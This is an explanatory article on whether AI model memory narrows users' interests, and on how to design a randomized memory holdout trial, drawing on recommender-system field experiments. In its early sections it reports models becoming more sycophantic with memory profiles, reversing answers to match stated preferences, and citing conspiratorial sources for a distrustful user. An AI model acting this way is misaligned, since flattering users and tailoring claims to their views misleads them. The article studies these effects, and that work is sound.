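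One of the memories was a placebo: "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." If merely having a personal note changed a model's behavior, this one should have changed it too. Averaged over the six models, it had no detectable effect on any of Hagar's five outcomes, and the largest shift in how often a type of article appeared was 2.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 cited more right-leaning sources with the houseplant memory, and Claude Fable 5.1 cited the designated right-leaning publisher more often. But five outcomes and six models make 30 comparisons, and one or two of those would look significant by chance alone.

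Memories about a favourite publisher had a large effect on which sources the answers cited. For example, a question about control of the Senate might be paired with a memory that the user likes to read Reuters. Such memories raised the share of answers with the named publisher among the first three citations by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 for right-leaning ones. The increases were almost the same when Hagar compared these answers with the houseplant answers instead of those without memory.

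This is strong evidence that a relevant note can steer an answer, but steering an answer does not always narrow it. The OpenAI models cited only about three sources per answer, so adding the favourite probably meant leaving something else out. The Anthropic models cited six or seven of the ten articles and mostly moved the favourite up the list. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the first three citations politically to the right. Since all six models leaned left without memory, this brought the average closer to an even balance. A memory that the user was a Democrat produced a smaller shift to the left, which Hagar could not distinguish from zero in his main comparison.

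Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised citations of the false or conspiratorial articles by 6.3 points on average. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited them in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, while the OpenAI models never cited them. Some answers may have cited the articles to rebut them. Citations that did not rebut an article widened the range of claims the assistant offered but hardly improved it.

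Hagar ran the models in an open-source program, not in ChatGPT or Claude, and ensured that every favourite publisher appeared in the search results. In ordinary use, a favourite will often have published nothing on the subject, so the typical effect should be smaller. But commercial memories build up over many conversations and can hold far more than one sentence.

### Agreeing with the user

An answer can cover the usual points and still leave out the one the user least wants to hear. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, researchers at MIT and Penn State had 38 people, most of whom did not share the same politics, use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They counted a model as agreeing if its advice did not suggest the person had done anything wrong.

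The models answered with no context, with a participant's conversations, with a short memory profile based on those conversations, or with artificial conversations unrelated to the participant. The profile raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's agreement did not change significantly with the profile, but rose 25% with the full conversations. GPT 5.1's agreement did not change significantly with either.

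The artificial conversations, a kind of placebo, raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the houseplant placebo had no effect. Shomik Jain, the study's lead author, suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content (Zewe, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, MIT News). A one-sentence placebo is therefore not enough to test a memory feature that adds thousands of words to each prompt. Length is a poor explanation for the profile's effect, though, because the profile is a condensed version of the conversations.

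The same participants rated how closely political explanations reflected their own views. Conversations brought the explanations closer to a participant's views only when the model could infer those views correctly, and the rating then rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Participants said Claude Sonnet 4 inferred their views correctly for 45% of them and GPT 4.1 Mini for 71%. If this holds more generally, explanations should become more one-sided as an assistant learns more about someone's politics, but two weeks of conversation is too little to show it.

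In a separate test, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in users' profiles, and 94.8% of the answers switched sides. The models were evidently following the profile. A user who reads only one of those answers couldn't tell that someone with the opposite preference had received the opposite answer.

### When an agent makes the choices

The tests so far cover individual answers. Matz and colleagues also studied whole collections by having AI agents pick films, books and podcasts on behalf of their 348 participants. The best way to isolate the effect of personal information is to compare agents that had it with agents that did not.

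The researchers varied what an agent knew and whether it picked everything at once or one item at a time. The table shows how varied each set of picks was compared with a random selection from the catalogue, in standard deviations. Lower numbers mean less variety. The first number in each cell is based on the embedding distance between items and the second on topic entropy.

| What the agent knew about the person | Picked all at once | Picked one at a time |
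|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.20 / −0.10 | −0.59 / −1.05 |
| A summary of their ChatGPT history | −0.62 / −0.37 | −0.84 / −0.49 |
| Their own picks from the same catalogue | −0.72 / −0.39 | −1.39 / −1.72 |

When agents picked everything at once, both kinds of personal information reduced variety on both measures. When they picked one item at a time, knowing the person's own picks reduced it much more. In that condition, the researchers added each new pick to the list of past choices before asking for the next, so an agent that first picked a few thrillers could treat them as further evidence of the person's taste. This is close to the feedback loop that people worry about, but it leaves out the person, who might get bored with similar items.

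When agents picked one at a time, the ChatGPT summary made their picks more alike in content but more evenly spread over topics than those of an agent with no information. The agent with no information tended to stay in a few categories, and the summary seems to have led it to pick from others. Some of the loss of variety that people might blame on memory therefore occurs without memory.

The test with Facebook pages also points this way. An agent based on GPT-4o chose between pairs of pages that a user already followed, with 50 pairs for each of 1,000 users. Compared with picking at random, the agent lowered topic entropy by 0.31 standard deviations when it knew about the user and by 0.21 when it knew nothing about them. Roughly two thirds of the narrowing therefore came from letting the model choose, and the rest came from personal information.

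### What users do with a narrower answer

None of these tests shows how an assistant's answers affect the user's next prompt. Suppose that, without memory, an assistant would mention running in 10 of every 100 answers it gives the woman who has taken up running, and that with memory it mentions running in 50. The same 40 extra mentions could affect her prompts in different ways. If she follows up on a quarter of them, she will ask ten more questions about running. If she ignores them all, the narrower answers won't change her prompts. If they irritate her, she may ask for "anything except running", or delete the note and ask about the Ottoman Empire again.

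The little evidence on how people react is mixed. In the catalogue experiment by Matz and colleagues, the order of the titles had little effect on how varied people's own choices were. Tan and colleagues cite experiments by Nikhil Sharma and others in which people who searched by chatting with a model sought more one-sided material, particularly when the model reinforced their views. Those experiments covered a single search task, so they can't show whether people would still follow the assistant after several months or tire of it.

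## How would a randomized memory holdout work?

In a memory holdout, researchers withhold memory from randomly chosen users and compare them with users who have it. They need this randomization to find out whether people follow an assistant's narrower answers for months or tire of them. No published holdout appears to have measured narrowing, but several trials have randomized memory for other purposes, and they show much of what a good holdout would need.

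*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with assigning people non-randomly. The study compared a stress-support chatbot that remembered readings from a smart ring with one that remembered only conversations. The 60 participants were mostly assigned according to which of two flyers they had answered, one of which invited people to try the ring. Over four weeks, stress fell by 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other. The difference was not statistically significant, but even a clear one might have arisen because people who want a ring differ from those who don't. Comparing periods before and after a release has a similar weakness. Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of people's messages after new GPT versions came out, but each release may also have changed who used the model and for what.

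*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, randomly assigned participants to talk about relationships with a chatbot that had no memory, one that received summaries of their earlier sessions, or one that received a profile based on a survey. The 992 people in the analysis completed five daily sessions. Over those sessions, they felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful, and these changes happened at about the same rate in all three groups. If the researchers had followed only people whose chatbot had memory, they might have credited memory with changes that came from using a chatbot every day.

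The trial can't show narrowing, because the researchers set each day's topic. It does provide some evidence that memory changes what people type. In an exploratory analysis, the number of personal details in participants' messages rose faster with memory than without it (p = 0.011), although participants did not report disclosing more.

### Who takes part, and from when

Researchers could randomize existing users or new ones. Existing users already have stored notes, and any narrowing those notes cause may be well under way. Withholding memory from them would show the effect of stopping memory rather than starting it. New users have no notes, but they also have no earlier prompts for comparison, and many soon stop using the assistant. The new users in Li and colleagues' persona experiment averaged only about eleven exchanges.

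One compromise is to give new users a month with memory off and then randomize those who are still active. Their prompts from that month provide a baseline, and many of the people likely to lose interest will already have left. The result would then apply only to people willing to use an assistant without memory for a month, which excludes anyone who would have stayed only for the memory.

Researchers should decide who is eligible before they assign anyone. They might exclude children, business accounts whose settings an employer controls, and people who rely on a stored note for their safety, such as a record of a severe allergy. Because one person's memory feature could affect how someone else uses the assistant, they might also assign whole households to the same group. They then analyze everyone in their assigned group, including people who later turn memory off. The average difference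 between the randomly assigned groups is called the assignment effect.

### Four arms instead of two

A holdout with two arms, or groups, measures the effect of the memory feature as a whole. That effect could come from writing the notes, from giving the model extra text with instructions for using it, from the details about this particular user in that text, or from the user knowing that the assistant remembers. Two additional arms help separate these influences. In both, the system writes real notes but doesn't give them to the model. One arm gives the model no notes at all, and the other gives it irrelevant placebo notes. The numbers of subjects below are invented.

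| Arm | Notes written about the user? | Added to the user's question | Average subjects asked about in month six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on | Yes | Relevant notes and instructions | 7.0 |
| Placebo notes | Yes | Irrelevant notes and the same instructions | 8.6 |
| Unused notes | Yes | Nothing | 8.9 |
| Memory off | No | Nothing | 9.0 |

Users cover two fewer subjects with memory on than with memory off. Most of that drop, 1.6 subjects, is the difference between memory on and placebo notes. The model receives the same instructions and a similar amount of text in those two arms, so this part of the drop comes from the information about the user in the notes. This comparison comes closest to what people usually mean when they worry that memory narrows someone.

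The difference of 0.3 between placebo notes and unused notes is the effect of giving the model any notes and instructions. The remaining 0.1, between unused notes and memory off, is the effect of writing notes without using them, which can affect people only if they know about it. Someone might avoid a medical question because the system could store it, or leave out background because they expect the assistant to know it already.

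Akbulut and colleagues' trial shows why a placebo arm is useful. In the first session, when the assistant had no earlier conversations to remember, people in the memory group were already 0.35 standard deviations less inclined to take its advice than people in the group without memory. The researchers suggest that the personalization instructions, which the model received from the start, may explain this. In a two-arm trial, researchers would count that difference as an effect of memory. They could detect it with placebo notes or by comparing the groups in the first few days, when there is little to remember.

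The placebo should match the real notes in length and number, so a single sentence like Hagar's houseplant note is too short. The notes should also be true, because a false note, such as one saying that someone is vegetarian, will make the model's answers worse. Researchers could ask everyone at sign-up for some dull facts, such as which hand they write with, and add them at the rate real notes accumulate. Loading an account with prepared material is practical. *What should AI forget?* (2026), a study of how people keep information out of an assistant's memory, gave 15 participants accounts that already held 12 saved memories and eight past conversations.

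The unused notes are also useful as a record of what the assistant would have remembered. If the system also wrote notes silently during the baseline month, researchers could identify people whose early notes were mostly about one subject and test whether memory narrowed those people more than others. Later notes would not work for this, because with memory on they partly reflect the assistant's influence.

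In this arm, both showing and hiding the notes cause problems. If the app announces each new note, users may notice that the assistant never uses any of them. If it hides the notes, users cannot correct or delete them, which would be hard to justify without their consent.

### Why each person should keep the same setting for months

A cheaper design would switch memory on and off for the same person and compare her sessions. Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) did something like this in *MemUse*, using an AI diary companion called Luke. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 40 people held 1,872 sessions with it, and each session was randomly assigned one of seven memory conditions. In one condition, the model received only a summary of earlier conversations. In the other six, it could also draw on the most important 10%, 50% or 100% of the user's earlier messages, receiving either all of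 that material or the ten most relevant passages.

With more memory, the model's accuracy on standard tests of direct questions about past conversations rose from 19.7% to 70.1%, but users were no more satisfied. Sumida and colleagues excluded 11 users, most of whom gave almost the same rating every time, and applied other filters, which left 1,270 sessions. In those sessions, the average rating in every condition was within 0.06 standard deviations of the rating with the summary alone.

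Memory could still affect satisfaction. Every condition included the summary, so the trial compared different amounts of memory and never tested an assistant without any. Users could also read summaries of their past conversations before each session, which might have reminded them of old subjects regardless of what the model received.

The extra material may also have had little influence on what Luke wrote. Sumida and colleagues examined 72 moments when users referred to something from an earlier conversation. With the full history available, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions about those facts, but it mentioned only 7.9% of the facts in its ordinary replies. That fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a user's whole history hardly changed the variety of answers. Researchers running a holdout should therefore measure how often stored notes change the assistant's answers. If they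 rarely do, finding no narrowing would be weak evidence about a memory system that the model does use.

Even if one condition had no memory at all, switching memory on and off by session would miss narrowing that builds up. Suppose each session with memory slightly but lastingly strengthens a woman's interest in running. After 40 sessions, half of them with memory, she asks about running more often whether memory is on or off. Her two kinds of session show no difference, although memory has narrowed what she asks about. If she had kept memory throughout while another randomly chosen person had none, the accumulated effect would show up as a difference between them. Switching by session can still detect immediate effects, such as whether people ask more follow-up questions when the assistant mentions a known interest.

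Effects can also fade or grow over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found chatbots that tried to build a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than chatbots that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. The researchers also randomized whether the model could see a person's earlier chats, which had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

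Users might follow an assistant's reminders about running at first, then start to ignore them after a few weeks. The assistant's memory of a new user also starts empty and takes time to fill. It therefore seems reasonable to keep each user on the same setting for at least six months and take measurements every month.

### One outcome, chosen in advance

A memory holdout could follow the size and organization of the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at MIT and OpenAI gave people ChatGPT accounts set up for one of nine conditions, which combined three formats (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation. They asked people to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and complete weekly questionnaires. The 981 people who finished produced more than 300,000 messages.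 The trial didn't test memory or narrowing, but researchers could supply accounts with fixed memory settings in the same way. They would have to let everyone choose their own subjects, which Fang and colleagues did in only one of their three kinds of conversation.

However, the trial's main statistical models adjusted for time spent chatting, which differed between the groups. People with a voice chatbot talked for about 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, while people using text chatted for 4.4 minutes. The models therefore compare text and voice users who chatted for equally long, and these are probably different kinds of people, because typing for six minutes may take more enthusiasm than talking for six minutes. With this adjustment, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than text. A short summary of the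 trial under its later title, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no main effects of the assigned conditions.

Researchers would make the same mistake in a memory trial if they adjusted for how much people used the assistant after assignment, since memory may change that. They can safely adjust for what people did in the baseline month.

They should also name one primary outcome before they see any data, and register it publicly along with the month of measurement, the exclusions and the analysis. With paid participants, topic entropy in the memory-free probe at month six would be a good choice. Few ordinary users would complete a monthly exercise, so a company would do better to use the topic entropy of a fixed number of logged prompts and invite a random subsample to do the probe.

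If researchers instead tested 20 independent outcomes, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if memory had no effect. Akbulut and colleagues corrected for this across their registered outcomes and labelled their other results exploratory. They also replaced one registered analysis with another and explained why in a footnote. Registration lets readers see such changes.

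### Giving memory and taking it away

Suppose that after six months the memory group asks about seven subjects and the group without memory asks about nine. The assistant might be steering people only while memory is on, or their interests might have changed for good. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can add a second stage in which they randomize again within each group, so that half the people with memory lose it and half the people without it gain it, and then wait another six months. The table shows what they would find in the two extreme cases, again with invented numbers.

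| Memory in months 1–6, then 7–12 | Subjects at month 6 | At month 12 if narrowing reverses | At month 12 if narrowing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, then on | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| On, then off | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Off, then on | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Off, then off | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The people who lose memory provide the main test. If they return to nine subjects while those who keep it stay at seven, the narrowing depended on the notes. If they stay at seven, they now want to ask about fewer subjects. A partial recovery, to eight, say, would suggest both. Giving other people memory halfway through repeats the original experiment with more experienced users, which helps show whether memory narrows only what beginners ask.

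People will notice when their assistant loses its memory. They may be annoyed, and they will have to explain their knee injury and their marathon again, which will make their prompts look different for a few weeks. Sumida and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this annoyance: in sessions where users often referred back to earlier conversations, longer messages were associated with lower satisfaction. Researchers should therefore wait some weeks before measuring, and rely on the probe more than on the log. They should also save the notes so that people can have them back at the end.

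People without memory can get around the restriction by continuing one conversation for weeks, because the model still has access to their earlier messages in it. If many did this, the two groups would receive similar answers and the trial would underestimate memory's effect. Researchers can check by comparing how long conversations last in each group.

Researchers also need to decide what information the assistant starts with when people gain memory at month seven. It could begin with no notes, or it could draw on six months of old chats and have a lot of information about each person on the first day. In the unused-notes arm, the system has already written notes from those chats, so researchers can choose the second option by letting the assistant use them.

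### How many people?

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Researchers usually express it as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. With n people per arm, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

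n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by adjusting for a measure from the baseline month. If that measure has a correlation of 0.7 with the final outcome, it accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variation between people, so they need only 51% as many.

| Smallest effect to detect (d) | People per arm | With a baseline correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
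| 0.3 | 175 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 20,000 |

Suppose topic entropy has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits. A d of 0.1 is then a fall of 0.08 bits, equivalent to asking about roughly 5% fewer equally common topics, and a d of 0.02 is equivalent to about 1% fewer. A d of 0.02 could also come from a large effect on a few people, for example if memory narrowed one user in 50 by a full standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else.

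If a trial the size of Fang and colleagues' split its 981 people between memory on and memory off, it could detect a d of about 0.18, or 0.13 with a good baseline measure. Testing several outcomes requires more people. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per arm to detect a d of 0.3 with at least 90% power, whereas the formula gives 233 for a single outcome with that power. They probably needed more people because they used a stricter threshold to correct for multiple tests.

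The two additional arms can also require many more people. In the invented example, memory as a whole reduced the number of subjects by two, but the difference between placebo and unused notes was only 0.3. Detecting an effect about a seventh as large takes more than 40 times as many people. Most trials could recruit enough people to measure the effect of the whole feature, and perhaps to compare real notes with placebo notes, but not to separate the remaining parts.

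Fang and colleagues paid $100 to each person who completed four weeks. At that rate, a six-month trial with two arms large enough to detect a d of 0.1 without a baseline would cost about $2 million. Detecting a d of 0.02 would cost about $50 million. In practice, only a company could look for the smaller effect, by randomizing a feature among people who already use its product.

### When memory keeps people from leaving

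Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can stop being comparable when people leave. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people, and after six months 950 remain with memory and 920 without. Suppose also that memory changes nobody's range of subjects. The 920 people who would have stayed either way have an average entropy of 3 bits. The other 30 stay only because memory saves them from explaining one big project again and again, and they average 1.5 bits. The group with memory then averages

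(920 × 3 + 30 × 1.5) / 950 ≈ 2.95 bits

The gap of 0.05 bits arises only because memory kept some narrow users from leaving, but it could be mistaken for narrowing. With a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, this false effect is a d of about 0.06, roughly three times as large as a d of 0.02.

Researchers cannot tell which 30 people would have left without memory, but they can work out how much those people could matter. The method is known as Lee bounds, after the economist David Lee. The extra people make up

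(0.95 − 0.92) / 0.95 ≈ 3.2%

of those who remain with memory. At one extreme, they are the narrowest 3.2%. Researchers remove the 30 lowest entropy scores from the memory group, recalculate its average and compare it with the average of all 920 people in the other group. At the other extreme, they are the broadest 3.2%, so researchers put the low scores back and remove the 30 highest. The two results are bounds on the effect of memory among people who would have stayed either way.

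If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, each trim shifts the average by about 0.06 bits. If the memory group's average is 0.10 bits lower before trimming, the bounds are −0.16 and −0.04, and memory narrows people in both cases. With the gap of 0.05 from the example, the bounds are about −0.11 and +0.01, so departures alone might explain the difference.

A larger sample makes each bound more precise but doesn't bring the two closer together. A company could enrol 39,200 people per arm to look for a d of 0.02 and still be unable to detect it, because a three-point gap in dropout adds an uncertainty of about 0.07 standard deviations in each direction. To get that below 0.02, it would have to keep the gap under about 0.7 points. The same three-point gap creates more uncertainty when overall dropout is high. If 39% remained in one group and 36% in the other, researchers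 would have to trim 7.7% instead of 3.2%.

Dropout that high is realistic. Only 981 of the 2,539 people (39%) who enrolled in the trial by Fang and colleagues completed it. Akbulut and colleagues lost about 10% of their participants over five days, with no significant difference between the groups. Similar dropout rates are reassuring, but they don't prove that the same kinds of people left. Memory might keep people with one big project while driving away people who value their privacy. Lee bounds can fail in that case, because they assume that memory never makes anyone leave.

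Rules for excluding participants can cause the same problem. Fang and colleagues removed people who sent too few messages or missed too many daily tasks. If memory saves people follow-up questions, a minimum number of messages would remove more people from the memory group. The best protection is to keep measuring everyone. Someone who has stopped using the assistant can still do the probe by email, and paying her may cost less than enrolling more people.

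### Where to run it, and what people agree to

A company could run a holdout inside its own product by leaving memory off for randomly chosen users. It would have enough users, and they would be using the assistant for their own purposes. The company would also control both the notes and what the model receives, which the unused-notes and placebo arms require. Companies often test features under their general terms of service, but those terms seem a weak basis for a six-month study that sorts people's conversations by subject and opinion, or that gives some people deliberately useless notes.

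The study by Fang and colleagues is a better precedent. An ethics board approved it, and participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data and conversations. OpenAI removed identifying information before passing the data to MIT. When researchers ask for consent, the results apply only to people who agree, but the groups remain comparable if researchers ask before assignment.

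University researchers can build their own chat website, as Sumida and colleagues did, and control every arm of the experiment without a company's help. But participants can still open ChatGPT in another tab, with memory on. Akbulut and colleagues found that their results held up after accounting for outside AI use. Such use would be a bigger problem for a six-month study of everything a person asks about, since participants may bring only some of their topics to the research site.

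The terms of consent can also affect the outcome. Participants in the diary study agreed to the public release of their conversations, and the researchers told them to share only what they were comfortable making public. They had a month to withdraw, and one person did. These terms protect participants, but anyone who leaves out their health, debts and marriage will look narrower than they are. If most people in every arm did that, an effect of memory would be harder to find, so a study of narrowing should promise to keep conversations private.

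A browser extension would let people keep their own accounts. It could turn memory off for some participants and send copies of their prompts to the researchers without the company's cooperation. It would usually miss prompts typed in the phone app, and participants could change the setting back. Researchers could not see which notes the model received, and they probably could not run the unused-notes arm. Participants would have to consent to the account change and to the copying of their messages, which may also contain information about friends or colleagues who have not consented.

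*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) did part of this by hand. Participants uploaded the memory from their ChatGPT accounts, then asked questions in new chats and shared the links. Those with stored memories reported whether they had known about the feature, and everyone was offered instructions at the end of the survey for turning personalization off. In a six-month holdout, giving those instructions at the start might lead many people in the memory group to turn personalization off.

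Volunteers may not already understand memory, so the consent form has to explain what the assistant stores. It also has to say that, for six months, the study may turn memory on or off or replace the stored notes. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of how personal information affects software that people build with ChatGPT, 15 of 20 participants knew that information could carry over between conversations, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. If the form also says that the researchers expect memory to narrow what people ask, some participants will deliberately ask about more varied topics.

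The form can describe the study as research on how people use an assistant, and researchers can explain the hypothesis afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues told participants at the end which group they had been in and what the study was for, then let them ask to have their data deleted. After a memory holdout, researchers would also need to tell participants about any placebo notes and remove those notes from their accounts.

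## What happened when other platforms withheld personalization from random users?

Companies that recommend podcasts, products and posts have already taken part in experiments much like a memory holdout. In these experiments, random users get a version of the service that makes less use of their history. On Spotify, people who got personalized suggestions listened to a narrower range of podcasts. The evidence on whether personalized feeds change people's beliefs is mixed. AI assistants differ from these services in ways that could make the effects of memory weaker or stronger.

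### Podcasts on Spotify

Spotify ran the experiment closest to a test of narrowing. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analyzed data on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the app. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app showed them all a row of ten suggestions, called "Podcasts to Try", near the top of its home page. For one group, a model picked the podcasts using each person's music history and demographics. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

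Holtz and colleagues measured variety as entropy over Spotify's 13 podcast categories. The table shows how listeners with personalized suggestions differed from those without them, by where in the app they started listening.

| | Whole app | Home page | Search, library and other sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people who played a podcast | +36.3% | +59.2% | +12.6% |
| Plays per user | +28.9% | +55.8% | +10.5% |
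| Entropy, listeners only | −11.5% | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Entropy, all users | +21.2% | +29.8% | +7.4% |

The last two rows show opposite effects because someone who plays no podcasts has an entropy of zero. Personalization brought in 36% more listeners, but the average listener's choices were 11.5% less varied. Multiplying 1.363 by 0.885 gives 1.21, which is the 21% rise across all users. Only the figure for listeners measures how varied listening was among people who played podcasts.

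That figure has a weakness, however, because the two sets of listeners are not comparable. Fewer than one user in ten played any podcast, and some people listened only because of the personalized suggestions. Departures can spoil a memory holdout in the same way. Holtz and colleagues tried to estimate the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and got a fall of 0.07 on their scale, or about 0.10 bits, almost the same as the raw gap between the two sets of listeners. But the estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture every relevant difference between these people and those who listened only because of the personalized suggestions, and it is probably hard to tell from those three facts how curious someone is.

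If the estimate is right, personalization lowered variety by about 0.15 standard deviations. A memory holdout would need roughly 700 people per arm to detect an effect of that size without a baseline measure. Spotify's listeners also became more different from one another (a measure of diversity across people rose about 6%), so pooling everyone's listening would have hidden the narrowing within individuals' listening.

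The smaller fall in variety outside the home page could mean that the suggestions changed what people looked for on their own, as Holtz and colleagues propose. A simpler possibility is that people used search or their library to return to podcasts they had found in the row of suggestions, because the row disappeared as soon as they played or followed a podcast. Those plays would count as listening outside the home page even if people's tastes had not changed.

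### Did the narrowing last?

Holtz and colleagues followed the same users until mid-July. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the two weeks ended, and some disappeared. They conclude that brief exposure to personalized suggestions does not change what people listen to in the long run.

This is harder to judge because Spotify launched the personalized row for everyone in late May, in a less prominent position. Both groups then had personalized suggestions, so they might have become alike even if the first group had never returned to its old habits. Only the first few weeks of May allow a comparison between people who had lost the personalized row and people who had never had it.

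The suggestions also stayed fixed for the whole experiment and the model didn't learn from what people played, so the feedback loop that might make an assistant's memory more powerful over time could not develop. The quick fade is some evidence that the effect of a brief nudge doesn't last, but it is weak evidence about a system that updates its notes for a year.

The experiment does show that a large company can set up a holdout easily. Spotify sorts its users into 10,000 random groups by username and keeps some groups out of home-page experiments for long periods. At the time, it did not reshuffle the groups between experiments, so everyone in a group had been through the same earlier tests. A company planning a memory holdout would do better to draw new groups.

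Other field experiments have had mixed results on whether personalization narrows what each person consumes. Holtz and colleagues cite one by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, who found that personalizing a news site reduced the diversity of what each person read, even in sections that were not personalized. Lee and Hosanagar found that adding a recommender to an online store left individual variety unchanged or increased it. The experiments differed in their algorithms, settings and measures, and also in what they compared. Lee and Hosanagar compared having a recommender with having none, whereas Spotify compared personalized suggestions with popular ones. A memory holdout is more like Spotify's experiment, because an assistant without memory still answers.

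### Products on Alibaba

Tianshu Sun and his co-authors went further and removed personal data from the recommendations. For *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), they worked with the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba to simulate a strict privacy law in an experiment with 555,800 customers. One group's home page made recommendations from demographic details and past browsing, clicks and purchases, while the other group's used none of this data.

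Without personal data, the algorithm concentrated its recommendations on fewer products. The click-through rate was 75% lower, according to USC Marshall's 2023 summary of the study, and the value of purchases was 81% lower. The harm was greatest for small merchants and unusual products, which suggests that purchases became more concentrated too.

These findings describe all customers together, so they don't show whether personalization broadens what each person sees. Without personal data, a home page might show everyone the same popular phone, rice cooker and raincoat. That selection is narrow for the platform as a whole, but it could be wider for a runner whose personalized page would have shown ten pairs of running shoes. To find out how personalization affects individuals, researchers would have to calculate the variety of each customer's page separately.

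Customers also made up for some of the lost relevance by searching. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), a team that included Sun, report that less relevant recommendations on the home page led people to use the search box significantly more. If the 81% covers only purchases that began with a recommendation, total spending must have fallen by less, since some people will have searched for what they wanted. People whose assistant has no memory can similarly type in the background it would otherwise have remembered, which would reduce the difference between the groups in a holdout.

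Customers without personalized recommendations also visited the site less. If people without memory similarly used an assistant less, there would be fewer of their prompts to sample, which could hide narrowing in the memory group. An assistant should lose less relevance, though, because it still has the user's question, whereas Alibaba's home page had almost nothing left to indicate what a particular customer wanted.

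### Political posts on Facebook and Instagram

The Spotify and Alibaba experiments recorded users' behavior but not their beliefs. During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta to study both behavior and beliefs among Facebook and Instagram users. For three months, they randomly gave some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmically ranked one.

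*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, describes how chronological feeds changed what people saw. People with these feeds spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content there. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers still detected no effect on political attitudes or polarization.

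Two related experiments had similar results. In one, researchers removed most reshared posts from people's feeds for three months. Participants saw much less political news and knew less about the news as a result, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, but their attitudes did not change significantly. In the other, researchers showed people less content from politically like-minded sources. That did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* This experiment is the closest of the three to a test of narrowing because it made people's sources less one-sided. It suggests that doing so for a few months may not change their views.

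However, the experiment removed only the ranking. A chronological feed is still personalized, because it consists largely of posts from friends and accounts that the person chose, perhaps years earlier and perhaps because the algorithm had suggested them.

Researchers have also disputed whether the comparison group saw the normal algorithm. Meta took temporary emergency measures around the election that affected how it ranked posts, and critics later argued in *Science* that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feeds. If so, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, which could make the normal algorithm look better than it is and might partly explain why people with chronological feeds saw more untrustworthy content. A memory holdout could have the same problem if the company redesigned memory halfway through. Researchers would need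 a record of every version and, ideally, a promise from the company to keep one version running until the end.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why the Meta researchers may have found no change in attitudes. The team paid US users of X, formerly Twitter, to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either chronological or algorithmic, for about seven weeks in 2023. The algorithmic feed reorders posts and adds some from accounts the person doesn't follow. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study and the rest the algorithmic one, so the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

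The algorithmic feed showed posts from news organizations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. It also showed conservative posts 20% more often and liberal posts 3% more often.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed, on an index of views about policy and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Their party loyalties and feelings towards the two parties did not change detectably.

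Switching the algorithm off did not undo this. Among people who had been on the algorithmic feed, those who moved to the chronological feed scored only 0.017 standard deviations higher on the index than those who stayed. The p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.04 in either direction, so the sample was large enough to all but rule out a reversal of 0.12 and to show a real contrast with switching the algorithm on.

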